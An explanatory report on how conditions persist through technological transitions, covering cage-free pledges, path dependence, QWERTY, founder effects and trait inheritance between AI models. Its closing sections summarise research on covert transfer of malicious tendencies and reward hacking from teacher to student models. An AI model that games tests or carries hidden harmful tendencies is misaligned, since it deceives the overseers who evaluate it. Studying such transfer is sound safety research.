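# How present conditions carry forward through a technological transition

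## What it means for a present condition to carry forward

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology changes how most of an economy and its institutions work. Steam power and electricity each brought one about. Both are general-purpose technologies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) describes these as technologies that start out with much room for improvement and come to have many uses and many spillover effects. Such transitions destroy a great deal, but rarely everything. Firms, laws, habits and values from before the transition can persist after it, sometimes long after the reason for them has gone. A channel is a causal route by which a condition carries forward, and a carrier is whatever holds the condition on the way, such as a person, a firm, a statute or a text.

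The subject matters more in practice now because of the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least roughly as much as the industrial revolution did. If such a change is coming, anyone who improves something today has to ask how much of the improvement will survive it. Animal advocates have debated this question about eggs in unusual detail.

### The cage-free pledge

For about a decade, animal charities have pressed food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The pledges seem to have some effect. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare* (2023) puts the share of American hens in cage-free housing at about 4% in 2008 and almost 30% in 2021, though pledges may not explain all of that rise. It also cites an estimate that companies follow through on between 48% and 84% of their pledges.

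In July 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who think mostly about AI rather than animals, advised advocates to assign almost no value to the effects of cage-free egg pledges after an AI transition. They argued that once AI has remade the economy and human labour has lost its economic value, it is very unclear whether McDonald's would still honour a promise about eggs. McDonald's might not exist, and eggs and cages might be obsolete. Vaintrob and West would count only the suffering averted before the transition, unless an advocate has a specific and compelling story about why the effect would persist.

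They also put rough numbers on this. Saulius Šimčikas, whom the charity Anima International had hired to evaluate its Polish campaigns, had guessed that the pledges had a 1.5% chance of ceasing to be relevant each year until 2049, and a 2.5% chance each year for the century after that. Under those guesses, a pledge has an even chance of still being relevant after 37 years. Vaintrob and West used a steeper discount of 10% a year to illustrate a simple model, and the median fell to 9 years. A flat 10% from the first year would bring it below seven, so their curve must fall a little more gently than that. They call the model oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it, but they believe fairly strongly that some discount of this sort is worth applying.

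One reader objected by sketching six versions of 2050. The pledge was irrelevant in three of them, because no physical humans remained, food had changed completely, or nobody wanted McDonald's any more. It still mattered in the other three, where McDonald's had survived a radical change, AI had turned out about as important as the internet, or general AI had never arrived. The reader asked why those three should get a combined weight of nearly zero. The reply was that a world where McDonald's has no human workers is already very strange, that companies today use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to drop their pledges, and that an economy able to automate the restaurants would probably soon find something more profitable than battery cages. Both sides agreed that the internet-like case calls for no massive discount.

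That reply supports a steep discount better than it supports zero, because a promise that can fail at many points is less likely to hold but can still have value. They make a better argument for zero, which is that effects on a transformed world are about as likely to be bad as good. For example, a welfare rule that outlived the economic case for farming might help keep farming going.

### Existing, binding and making a difference

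Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three ways a condition can last. It can still exist, still bind someone, or still make a difference. A company's pledge to buy cage-free eggs exists as long as the company keeps it on its books. It binds if somebody buys different eggs because of it, so a pledge that the purchasing department has forgotten exists but doesn't bind. It makes a difference only if hens live differently than they would have without it. If the European Union banned cages, the company would still honour its pledge, but the pledge would no longer make a difference, because competitors that never made one would be buying cage-free eggs too.

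Šimčikas built these distinctions into a formula, though under other names:

years of impact = the sum, over all future years, of (b − r) × q

Here *b* is the cage-free share of the committed companies' hens if the companies fulfil their pledges. It gradually falls because firms merge, forget old promises, or go back to cheaper systems in a crisis. The counterfactual, *r*, is the share there would have been without any professional campaigning. It gradually rises, mostly because of a possible EU ban. The chance that the issue is still relevant is *q*, which accounts for the possibility of human extinction, social collapse, cultured meat or animals bred not to suffer. The sum came to 26 years. A cruder calculation gives 30 years, the gap between 2025, when companies implement a typical pledge, and around 2055, his informants' median guess for an EU ban.

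An AI transition could shrink this number through either *q* or *r*. Vaintrob and West concentrate on *q*. Šimčikas notes that AI might also make people much richer and so raise the demand for animal welfare. In that case *r* would rise, and the pledge would stop mattering because everyone would have caught up with it. The result is very sensitive to *r*. When Šimčikas substituted the intuitions of Anima's Polish chief executive and a different counterfactual, his estimate for past campaigns dropped from 193 animals helped per dollar to 107. He says that none of these inputs is a measurement.

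Some political scientists also judge turning points in history by whether they made a difference. According to a review of David Collier and Gerardo Munck's volume *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a juncture counts as critical only if it leaves a legacy of change beyond what would have happened without it. Making a difference is the hardest of the three to establish, since nobody observes the world without the event. It can also outlast the other two. A farmer who has paid for a cage-free barn may go on using it after the buyer drops the pledge, because the cost is already sunk. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the same reason in *Path Dependence* for the continued use of old equipment generally.

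### Path dependence and constant causes

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on which earlier events happened. Puffert contrasts this with outcomes that follow from current conditions alone and would be the same whatever the history. His introductory example is railway gauge, the width between the rails. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have usually favoured something broader. George Stephenson, who built early British railways, knew that gauge from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the gauge has persisted because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains.

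*Path dependency and contingency* (2012) describes a general pattern in which a first step could have gone another way, but going back becomes harder over time. Society has invested money in the chosen option and built up the knowledge it needs, and some people now have a stake in keeping it. Going back is possible but uncommon. Pierson (2000), who complains that political scientists often use the term "path dependence" without explaining it, ties it more narrowly to increasing returns, where an option becomes more worth choosing as more people choose it. That seems too narrow for this report, because it leaves out cases such as a statute that stays in force because it was once passed and nobody has got round to repealing it, whether or not anyone gains from others' obeying it.

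An apparent legacy of the past may instead be the product of a cause that is still operating. *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (Collier and Collier, 1991) lists such "constant causes", a term from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, among the rival explanations for any supposed legacy. Geography can be a constant cause. If a coast has one good harbour, shippers will build a port there, and if a war destroys the port, they will build another in the same place. They would do so even if everyone had forgotten the first port, because the harbour is still there.

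The egg industry has examples of both. Cages persist largely because they are cheap, and Vaintrob and West point out that farms that avoid cruelty struggle to compete without outside support. If all memory of the battery cage and the pledge were erased, a competitive market for cheap eggs would probably reinvent the cage, but nothing would bring back that particular promise. The cage will therefore survive a transition if its cost advantage does, even if no one hands it on. The pledge needs a carrier, because a past event can affect the present only through something that still exists.

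### Washing out and lock-in

Collier and Collier hold that every legacy must end at some point. Over a long enough horizon, this becomes an objection to trying to shape the future at all, because the effects of anything done now will "wash out", fading until the world is as it would have been anyway. The philosopher William MacAskill answers this objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. To escape the objection, an effect has to be path dependent, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the expected value of the future. The requirement of predictability rules out lasting effects that nobody could have foreseen. For example, a chance meeting in 1700 may have altered the identity of everyone now alive, but nobody at the time could have used it to steer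 the future.

Lasting through a transition is a much weaker requirement than the one MacAskill's argument depends on. An effect might survive the arrival of transformative AI and fade a century later, which would matter a good deal to the people or hens alive in that century but very little to his argument.

Lock-in is the usual word for the opposite of washing out. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. They depart from the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which key aspects of civilisation's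 future become almost impossible to change, because it leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a rash decision to freeze society in place the same as the settled view of people who have thought for centuries and remain open to argument.

MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still finds the word awkward. It suggests a state from which there is no escape, while some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never will. Defining lock-in as mere persistence also fails, since a society can be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, where conditions keep changing. Nor is there a clear threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction counts. He therefore treats "persistent path-dependence" as the central idea, with lock-in as a large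 amount of it. Economists of technology use the word more modestly, for a lead that later adopters no longer overturn. Railway gauge is locked in under their usage, which doesn't require a forecast of the next million years.

Whether a condition counts as having persisted also depends on how specifically it is described. MacAskill suggests that liberal values in the United States Constitution have persisted for some 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". Less of the founders' settlement has survived if it is described clause by clause. Likewise, a norm against cruelty to hens could outlast any particular rule about cages.

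### The channels

Finnveden and colleagues draw on history to identify what can end an established order: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. As an example of foreign intervention, Japan had almost completely suppressed guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. All four could bring change during earlier transitions, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of them and so make very long-lasting institutions feasible. The table lists the main channels through which conditions carry forward and what usually breaks each one.

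| Channel | What is carried | Carrier | How it is passed on | What usually breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | A technical standard or common practice | Connected equipment and its trained users | Each newcomer gains by matching those already there | A coordinated switch, or a technology that makes compatibility unimportant |
| Founder effects | Features of a first version or first group | An original design, charter or membership | Later versions begin as copies of earlier ones | A fresh start by someone who copies nothing |
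| Legal precedent and default | Rights, duties and legal categories | Statutes, contracts and court rulings | Courts follow past rulings; laws stay in force until repeal | Repeal, revolution, or the disappearance of what the law governs |
| Copied regulation | The structure of an older technology's rules | Legal texts and the agencies that apply them | Drafters facing something new adapt a familiar model | A bad fit that an accident or scandal exposes |
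| Incumbents who steer | Wealth, market position and political power | Firms, states and organised groups | Holders use present advantages to shape the new order | A stronger outsider, or a split among the incumbent's supporters |
| Habits, professions and bureaucracies | Skills, tastes and routines | People and the offices they work in | Training, imitation and recruitment | Generational change, or the end of the job itself |
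| Human text in AI training | Knowledge, assumptions and values | Written text, then trained models | Models learn patterns from text, and later models learn from earlier ones | Different data, or a different method of training |

A single case can fit several rows. Stephenson's gauge began as one engineer's habit, became a founder effect when others copied the early lines, and spread through increasing returns as new railways sought to connect with old ones. Politics then played a part. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, points to Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a fight between rival gauges, and to the Union's victory in the American Civil War, which sped up the same gauge's adoption in a country that had used more than twenty. Because several causes favored the gauge, removing one might have changed little, and it is hard to say how much each channel contributed.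 The latter problem affects most of the historical evidence.

### How a language model takes in text

The last row of the table depends on how developers build language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it written by people, and adjusts the numbers after each prediction to make the actual next word slightly more probable. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and many human attitudes, because all of these help to predict text. The pretrained model can continue a document but is unreliable as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, having people or other models score its attempts, and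 adjusting the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many developers also write a model spec, which describes how their models should behave and can guide the examples and the scoring. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its spec a constitution.

Present conditions can affect later systems at every stage. Jedlička calls the durable traces of early technical and governance choices "foundational imprints", and suggests that choices about training text and post-training may pass to successor models. Vaintrob and West describe two ways this could happen. Developers may reuse a spec or a training method out of something like inertia, and today's models write some of the text on which later models will train. They consider both fairly fragile. A future method might not need a constitution, and developers can train away an instilled behaviour if they find that customers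 dislike it.

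## Increasing returns and lock-in

Under increasing returns an old choice can last without anyone defending it, or even liking it, because newcomers gain by matching it. (Copying that brings no such gain is a founder effect.)

Increasing returns have several sources. The most familiar is fixed cost. A steelworks has to pay for its furnaces however little it makes, so its cost per ton falls as output rises. Another source is experience. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once real designs had spent time in the air. Coordination also brings gains, since a telephone is worth more when its owner can reach more people, and software firms write for the computers most people already have. Expectations can add to all of these. Puffert describes how makers and distributors of video recorders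 moved to the VHS format in the 1970s partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to win.

The sources of increasing returns probably differ in how well they last through a transition. Engineers' knowledge of a machine stays useful for as long as anyone wants the machine, while expectations about which technology people will adopt can reverse in weeks. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because developers use the best dam sites first.

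### Arthur's model

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that random early events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily efficient. Supply and demand aren't enough to predict which technology it will be, and ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge it afterwards.

In the 1983 working paper's model, everyone owns an outdated machine and keeps it until it breaks down. The owner must then immediately choose technology A or B and stay with it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. An outside observer knows all of this but not the order in which the machines break down, which supplies the "small events" of the title.

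Suppose that people value their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 8, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Someone who naturally prefers A then compares:

value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of A)

value of B = 8 + 0.1 × (earlier adopters of B)

At first everyone picks their favourite, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead over B by one, with equal chance. But the natural preference is worth only 2 points, the same as a lead of 20 adopters. If B has 70 adopters and A has 49, B is worth 15 even to someone who prefers A, and A is worth 14.9. That person picks B, which widens B's lead, so everybody picks B from then on.

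*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the process as a random walk between two barriers, each a point of no return. In this example, the barriers are a lead of 21 adopters in either direction. On average, a fair random walk reaches one of them after 441 adopters, the square of that distance, and half of all races finish within about 335 adopters. These figures assume that people facing a tie stay with their favourite. If they toss a coin instead, the average is about 414.

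A lead of 21 after 441 adoptions means a split of 231 to 210, or 52% to 48%. A market can therefore be locked in while the two technologies' shares still look close. Early luck also matters a lot, because a technology that gets ten adopters ahead at any time before lock-in has a 74% chance of winning.

However, the result depends heavily on tastes being evenly split. If 51% of arrivals naturally prefer A, A wins about 70% of the time. If 55% do, it wins more than 98% of the time. Small events decide the contest only when preferences are close to balanced.

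Stronger returns cause lock-in sooner. If each adopter added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 11 would be enough to lock a technology in, and reaching it would take 121 adopters on average. If adopters added nothing, or if returns diminished, neither technology would ever lock in, and their shares would tend towards half each in the long run.

The model also shows why late correction is expensive. A subsidy of just over 0.1 is enough to bring people who prefer B back to it when A leads by 21, but the subsidy has to exceed 10 when A leads by 120. That is as much as B was worth to them at the start.

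In Arthur's first version, neither technology is better than the other, so lock-in disappoints only the people who preferred the one that lost. In his second version, everyone agrees on the payoffs, yet the market still adopts the worse technology. Here A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and nobody ever tries B. If a hundred people adopt A, their payoffs add up to 1,495, whereas B would have given them 1,885.

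### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) provided the standard real-world example of lock-in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his writing machine so that its typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout, a lead that rivals could still have overcome. Rivals soon built typewriters without typebars, some with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typebar-free machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

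David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Employers had little reason to pay for training in a skill that a typist could take to another job. Better engineering let manufacturers change a layout more cheaply, while typists had more and more to unlearn, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

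David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s apparently showed that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), in Reason, presents their case for general readers. After a long search, they had found the Navy's report on its Dvorak experiment with a group called Dvorak International. In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak and improved by 75%, while 18 typists who took further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the report compared first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the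 QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests, instead of using the first score, was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself.

Earle Strong tested the Dvorak keyboard against QWERTY for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten government typists, training four hours a day, needed well over 25 days to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

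This disposes of the ten-day claim, but I-don't-need-to-retrain evidence of this kind is weaker against David's account of how QWERTY won.

Strong tested people who already knew QWERTY. That was the right test for an employer in the 1950s, but it is weaker evidence of what a beginner should have learned in 1890. David's account also predicts a high cost of retraining. Reason's other point, that computer users rarely reprogram their keyboards even though doing so is free, fits his account too, since those users would still have to learn the new layout.

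Puffert adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing instruction. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival layouts, but didn't show that any did so in the years when QWERTY took over. They cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) finds that QWERTY and its relatives were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. History probably helped determine which layout became standard, but typists seem to have lost rather little as a result.

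### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that the debate runs together claims of very different strength. They separate three:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life.
- **Second degree:** people later discover that another choice would have been better, but they couldn't have known it at the time.
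- **Third degree:** people knew of a better outcome, had a feasible way to reach it, and still failed to.

Only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens often, mainly because somebody could profit by preventing it. In Arthur's second version, an owner of B could pay the early adopters to choose it. The first would need a little over 6, the next a little over 5.7, and after twenty adopters people would choose B without being paid. The payments would total about 63, against a gain of 390 over a hundred adopters.

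This is a good argument where somebody owns the better technology and can foresee its value. In Arthur's model, nobody owns either technology. Foresight is often missing too. Early railway builders mostly served local traffic and didn't expect their lines to join into national networks.

The definition also has a problem. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of organising a switch like any other cost, so if getting everyone to move together is too expensive, the better outcome counts as infeasible and the case is no longer third-degree path dependence. That may be the right test for whether a government should step in, but it is a poor test of whether the past still shapes the present, because an outcome can be bad even when it can't be remedied.

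Britain's small coal wagons are the best example of this. Puffert reports the economic historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, with a return to society of about 24%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and regulation required it either to carry the collieries' outdated wagons or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. Van Vleck had earlier defended the wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries.

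The popular claim that markets routinely get stuck with much worse technologies has little support, but a more limited version holds up. Past events can determine which of several similarly good options is adopted, and a somewhat inferior choice can then last for a very long time. Large losses can also last when switching brings gains only after most people have switched and nobody can get them to do so.

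### When people leave

Suppose a rival technology is worth 15 more to each user than the current one, the current network is worth 50 to each user, and switching costs each user 30. A user who switches alone gains 15, loses 50 and pays 30, ending up 65 worse off. If everyone switches together, they keep the value of the network, but each still pays 30 to gain 15 and ends up 15 worse off.

The table gives each mover's net gain if the switching cost falls to 5, or if someone makes the two technologies compatible so that a user who moves can still deal with everyone who stayed.

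| Switching cost | Moves alone | Everyone moves together | Moves alone, technologies compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −65 | −15 | −15 |
| 5 | −40 | +10 | +10 |

Lowering the cost of switching does not make it worthwhile for anyone to switch alone. Users who were right to keep the old technology when switching was expensive would now all gain by moving together, but none will move first. Making the two technologies compatible solves this problem only if the switching cost is low. At a cost of 30, existing users stay with the old technology even if the two are perfectly compatible. Newcomers have no switching cost, so compatibility is enough to attract them to the new technology, and the old network may then shrink as its members retire.

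Lower switching costs also make a coordinated move easier. If a network's value is proportional to its size, then at a switching cost of 30 the remaining users follow once 65% have left, while at a cost of 5 they follow once 40% have left. A large customer, a regulator or an alliance of firms might be able to move 40% of users even if it could not move 65%.

Finally, a rival can be so much better that its advantage outweighs the benefit of the network. In this example it would have to be better by more than 80, or by more than 55 if switching is cheap. Improvements of that size become more common during a technological transition. Sometimes the old technology gets worse instead. Farmers often stay with chemical pesticides because their neighbours' spray kills the insects that natural pest control relies on, but Puffert notes that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes disrupted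 this reliance on chemicals.

### AI as a solvent

AI affects several of these numbers at once, most directly the cost of switching software. Many banks and government offices still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, and for a long time rewriting them took years of scarce expert labour. AI agents can now read old code, write a version in a modern language, test it and correct their own mistakes.

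Banks keep old COBOL programs mostly because of switching costs. A bank's customers don't care what language its ledger is written in, so the bank loses no network benefits by switching alone. If a rival language is better by 15, cutting the switching cost from 30 to 5 is enough to make the move worthwhile. Payment formats do have network effects, because each bank depends on the formats other banks use. AI could help there by writing converters, which would in effect make the formats compatible.

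Translation is only part of the cost, however, because firms also have to check the new program and reorganise work around it. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, warns that checking becomes the bottleneck if the ability to generate software grows faster than the ability to verify it. This seems especially likely for old systems, where the program may be the only full record of what it is meant to do. The saving from AI will therefore be largest where a firm can run the old and new programs side by side and compare their outputs automatically.

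### AI as a glue

The same tools can create new dependencies. Schieferdecker describes a "software production lock-in", in which a firm fits its workflows, tests, stored knowledge and staff skills to one company's AI models. The firm may own all its finished software and still find it expensive to change the system that produces it. Schieferdecker argues by analogy with cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces and poor portability have tied customers to their suppliers, but doesn't measure the effect for AI. An agent that can translate a bank's ledger can presumably also rewrite a workflow for a competitor's model, which would weaken the lock-in. Data that the supplier won't release would be harder to move.

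Coding models may also entrench whatever is already popular. Public code contains many more examples of a widely used library (a package of ready-made code) than of a new one, so a model trained on it will tend to write better code with the popular library and suggest it more often. Developers who accept the suggestion publish more code that uses the library, and later models train on that code. In Arthur's terms, each earlier adopter now adds more to a library's appeal for later adopters than before, so a smaller lead is enough to lock it in.

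A shared default could matter even more. Arthur's adopters decide separately, but a few coding models now advise many developers. If those models shifted the choice between two equally good tools from 50–50 to 55–45, the favoured tool's chance of winning would rise from 50% to more than 98%. This calculation assumes the size of the shift. Estimating it for real tools would require comparing what models choose with what suits the task, because a model that picks a popular library may be right.

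Developers of a new library can get around this by writing documentation for models to read while they work, or by generating thousands of worked examples for training. This is again the Liebowitz and Margolis remedy, in which an owner pays to get a better technology started. AI lowers the cost, but the remedy helps less with tools that nobody owns.

### Delegation as a technology

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies Arthur's model to the habit of handing work to AI without checking it. The value of adopting a way of working, A, is:

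U = P(n) / C + r × n

Here *n* is the number of people who work this way, *P* is the quality of what they get, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the gain from doing as others do. Arthur's payoffs always rise with adoption, but Hila lets quality fall once *n* passes a threshold, because unnoticed errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a practice is its quality divided by its effort, plus any benefit from conforming to what others do. Careful checking has a quality of 10 and an effort of 2, so its value is 5. Unchecked delegation has a quality of 8 and an effort of 1, so its value is 8 even before anyone else adopts it. Now suppose that everyone delegates, conforming adds 4, and the quality of delegation then halves to 4. Delegation still has a value of 8, while a lone user who goes back to checking gets 5. The quality of delegation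 would have to fall below 1 before anyone returned to checking alone.

Hila offers no data, and the conclusion depends on quality falling as use spreads. If models become more accurate faster than people become careless, quality could rise instead. Dividing by effort also makes almost any output look worth having as effort approaches zero, however bad the output is. But the trap can arise without that extreme case, as long as people notice the time they save more readily than the errors they pass on, and those who check fall behind those who don't.

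Hila proposes that institutions change the payoffs through audits, penalties and rules on disclosing AI use. In the example above, a penalty of more than 3 for unchecked work would make careful checking the better choice again, even for someone whose colleagues all still delegate.

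## Founder effects: how early choices are copied into later ones

An early choice can last even when nobody gains by matching it, as long as later versions begin as copies of earlier ones. Population geneticists call this the founder effect. When a few animals reach an island or a few families start a colony, their descendants can inherit only the gene variants those founders happened to carry, apart from new mutations and variants brought by later arrivals. The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, have an unusually high rate of Ellis–van Creveld syndrome, a form of dwarfism that often comes with extra fingers. Geneticists traced it to a single couple who arrived in 1744. The variant gave its carriers no advantage, but it became common because many people in this small, closed community descend from that couple.

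### What a small founding group loses

Geneticists often measure diversity as the chance that two gene copies, drawn at random from a population, differ. Suppose that N copies found a new population, which then grows quickly. Two copies drawn from the descendants go back to the same founding copy with probability 1/N, and in that case they are identical. Otherwise they go back to two separate founding copies, which differ as often as any two copies in the old population did. So, on average:

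diversity after = diversity before × (1 − 1/N)

Five founding copies of a gene keep 80% of the original population's diversity in that gene, and twenty keep 95%. People carry two copies of most genes, so five human founders have ten copies and keep 90%.

That is a mild loss overall, but rare variants are often lost entirely. If a variant made up 5% of the old population, five random copies will miss it 77% of the time. Slow growth increases the loss. A population that stays at five copies loses another fifth of its remaining diversity every generation, and after ten generations only about 11% is left.

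Natural selection can override founder effects. A strongly harmful variant soon disappears and a strongly useful one spreads, however common each was among the founders. Founder effects are clearest in traits that selection barely affects. The Amish variant could last partly because people with one copy of it are healthy.

The analogy with society is loose, mainly because people choose what to copy and can copy from strangers. A population can regain a lost gene variant only through mutation or migration, whereas a company can regain a good routine by hiring somebody who knows it. The founders of a colony or a firm also aren't usually a random sample. People who emigrate together often share a religion or a grievance, so they may start with much less variety than the formula predicts. Putting the number of a firm's founders into the formula therefore won't reliably predict how much variety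 will survive.

Founder effects should also be easier to break one case at a time than lock-in from increasing returns, because someone who stops copying an ancestor gives up no network benefits and doesn't need anyone else to move at the same time. But founder effects don't push everyone towards a single standard, so two colonies with different founders can stay different for centuries.

### Settlers and firms

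The geographer Wilbur Zelinsky proposed a social version in *The Cultural Geography of the United States* (1973). Under his doctrine of first effective settlement, the first group to establish a self-perpetuating society in a territory decisively shapes the territory's later culture. A few hundred colonists, or even a few score, could influence that culture more than tens of thousands of immigrants who came generations later. The newcomers found towns, churches and courts already running, and their children grew up among people who took these for granted.

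The doctrine is hard to test, because "effective" settlers are by definition the ones whose society lasted. Arriving first is probably an advantage, but large groups that arrive later can also have a lasting influence. Paola Giuliano and Marco Tabellini, in *The Seeds of Ideology* (2020), found that Americans today are more favourable to redistribution in places that had more European immigrants in the early twentieth century. They attribute this to immigrants who brought a preference for the welfare state with them.

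The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who coined the term "constant causes", made a similar claim about organisations in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). He compared American industries by when their form of organisation arose. Industries older than the factory, such as farming, still relied heavily on self-employed people and unpaid relatives in the mid-twentieth century, while newer industries employed more clerks and professionals. Stinchcombe suggested that an old form might last because it was still the most efficient, because tradition and vested interests protected it, or because the organisation faced no competitor with a better one. If a form lasts because it is efficient, as family labour on farms may be, its persistence isn't a founder effect.

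James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton later dealt with part of this problem by following individual technology companies in Silicon Valley, all young and of similar age. Some founders wanted formal rules and job descriptions, and others wanted staff to feel like a family. In *Building the Iron Cage* (1999), they reported that companies with bureaucratic founders went on to employ more managers and administrators than companies whose founders had relied on loyalty. In a follow-up study, they found that firms that changed their model lost staff faster, which helps explain why a founder's model might persist.

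Damon Phillips (2005) studied Silicon Valley law firms, which often begin when lawyers leave an older firm. New firms were more likely to promote women if their founders came from firms where women had held senior positions. Burton and Christine Beckman (2007) studied individual jobs within start-ups. If the first person in a job had an unusual background, their successor tended to leave sooner, apparently because the first person had shaped the job around an unusual mix of skills.

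This is better evidence than the comparison of industries, though none of it is experimental. A founder who likes bureaucracy may also choose a business that needs it. The studies show that founders' choices can outlast the circumstances in which they were made, but none of these firms went through a change as large as electrification, so the studies don't show whether such choices can also survive a technological transition.

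### From one model to the next

AI models can inherit behaviour from their predecessors more directly. Developers run an existing model on problems with checkable answers, keep the attempts that succeed, and include them in the training data for its successor. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (May 2026) argues that behaviour chosen for today's models will have a large influence on much more powerful ones, partly for this reason. The people who write model specs don't usually aim for that influence. OpenAI generally writes its spec for a point zero to three months ahead, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

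Forethought calls transmission through training data "direct inertia" because it happens without anyone deciding to keep anything. One might expect it to be weak, since developers select the old model's answers for correctness, and a correct proof shouldn't reveal much about the values of the model that wrote it.

Experiments have cast doubt on that expectation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in the required format, and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. When they asked the new model for its favourite animal, it picked the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The team also used "teacher" models with malicious tendencies, again filtering their output before training "student"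 models on it. These students gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for the students of ordinary teachers.

The owl effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this. If two models start from the same internal numbers, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any material moves it towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it. This is a founder effect in a strict sense because the trait passes only between models with the same starting point, and a developer who starts pretraining again from scratch should stop it from being passed on.

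Other traits pass through text that a person could read. Forethought describes an experiment on "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Researchers told a model to look for such tricks, kept only the attempts in which it hadn't used one, removed the instruction from the records and trained another model on them. The second model still became more prone to reward hacking, plausibly because the first had considered the tricks in its written reasoning, which was part of the training data. In another case, a student model picked up its teacher's positive attitude towards some target even though the researchers had other models filter the data and told those models what to look for.

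These experiments all show that transfer can happen, and they were designed to find it. The experimenters gave the teacher a strong, peculiar trait and trained the student on little besides the teacher's output. A commercial model learns from far more varied material, and its developer can then train it again. Forethought expects developers to have little trouble overriding a narrow behaviour they have noticed, since they can write training data to counter it. But it thinks broad attitudes could be hard to change quickly.

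How quickly one generation replaces another also matters. If each generation keeps 90% of a trait's strength, the trait loses half its strength in six to seven generations. That takes nearly two centuries for people, but less than two years for models that are replaced every three months. A trait will last even a decade of AI development only if it is copied very faithfully or somebody keeps reinforcing it.

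A model can also be shaped by its predecessors' reputation. People write about how Claude or ChatGPT behaves, later models train on that writing, and those models may come to act as described. Forethought infers this from experiments in which models behaved worse after training on text about misbehaving AI. Post-training removed most, but not all, of that effect.

### Family trees of open models

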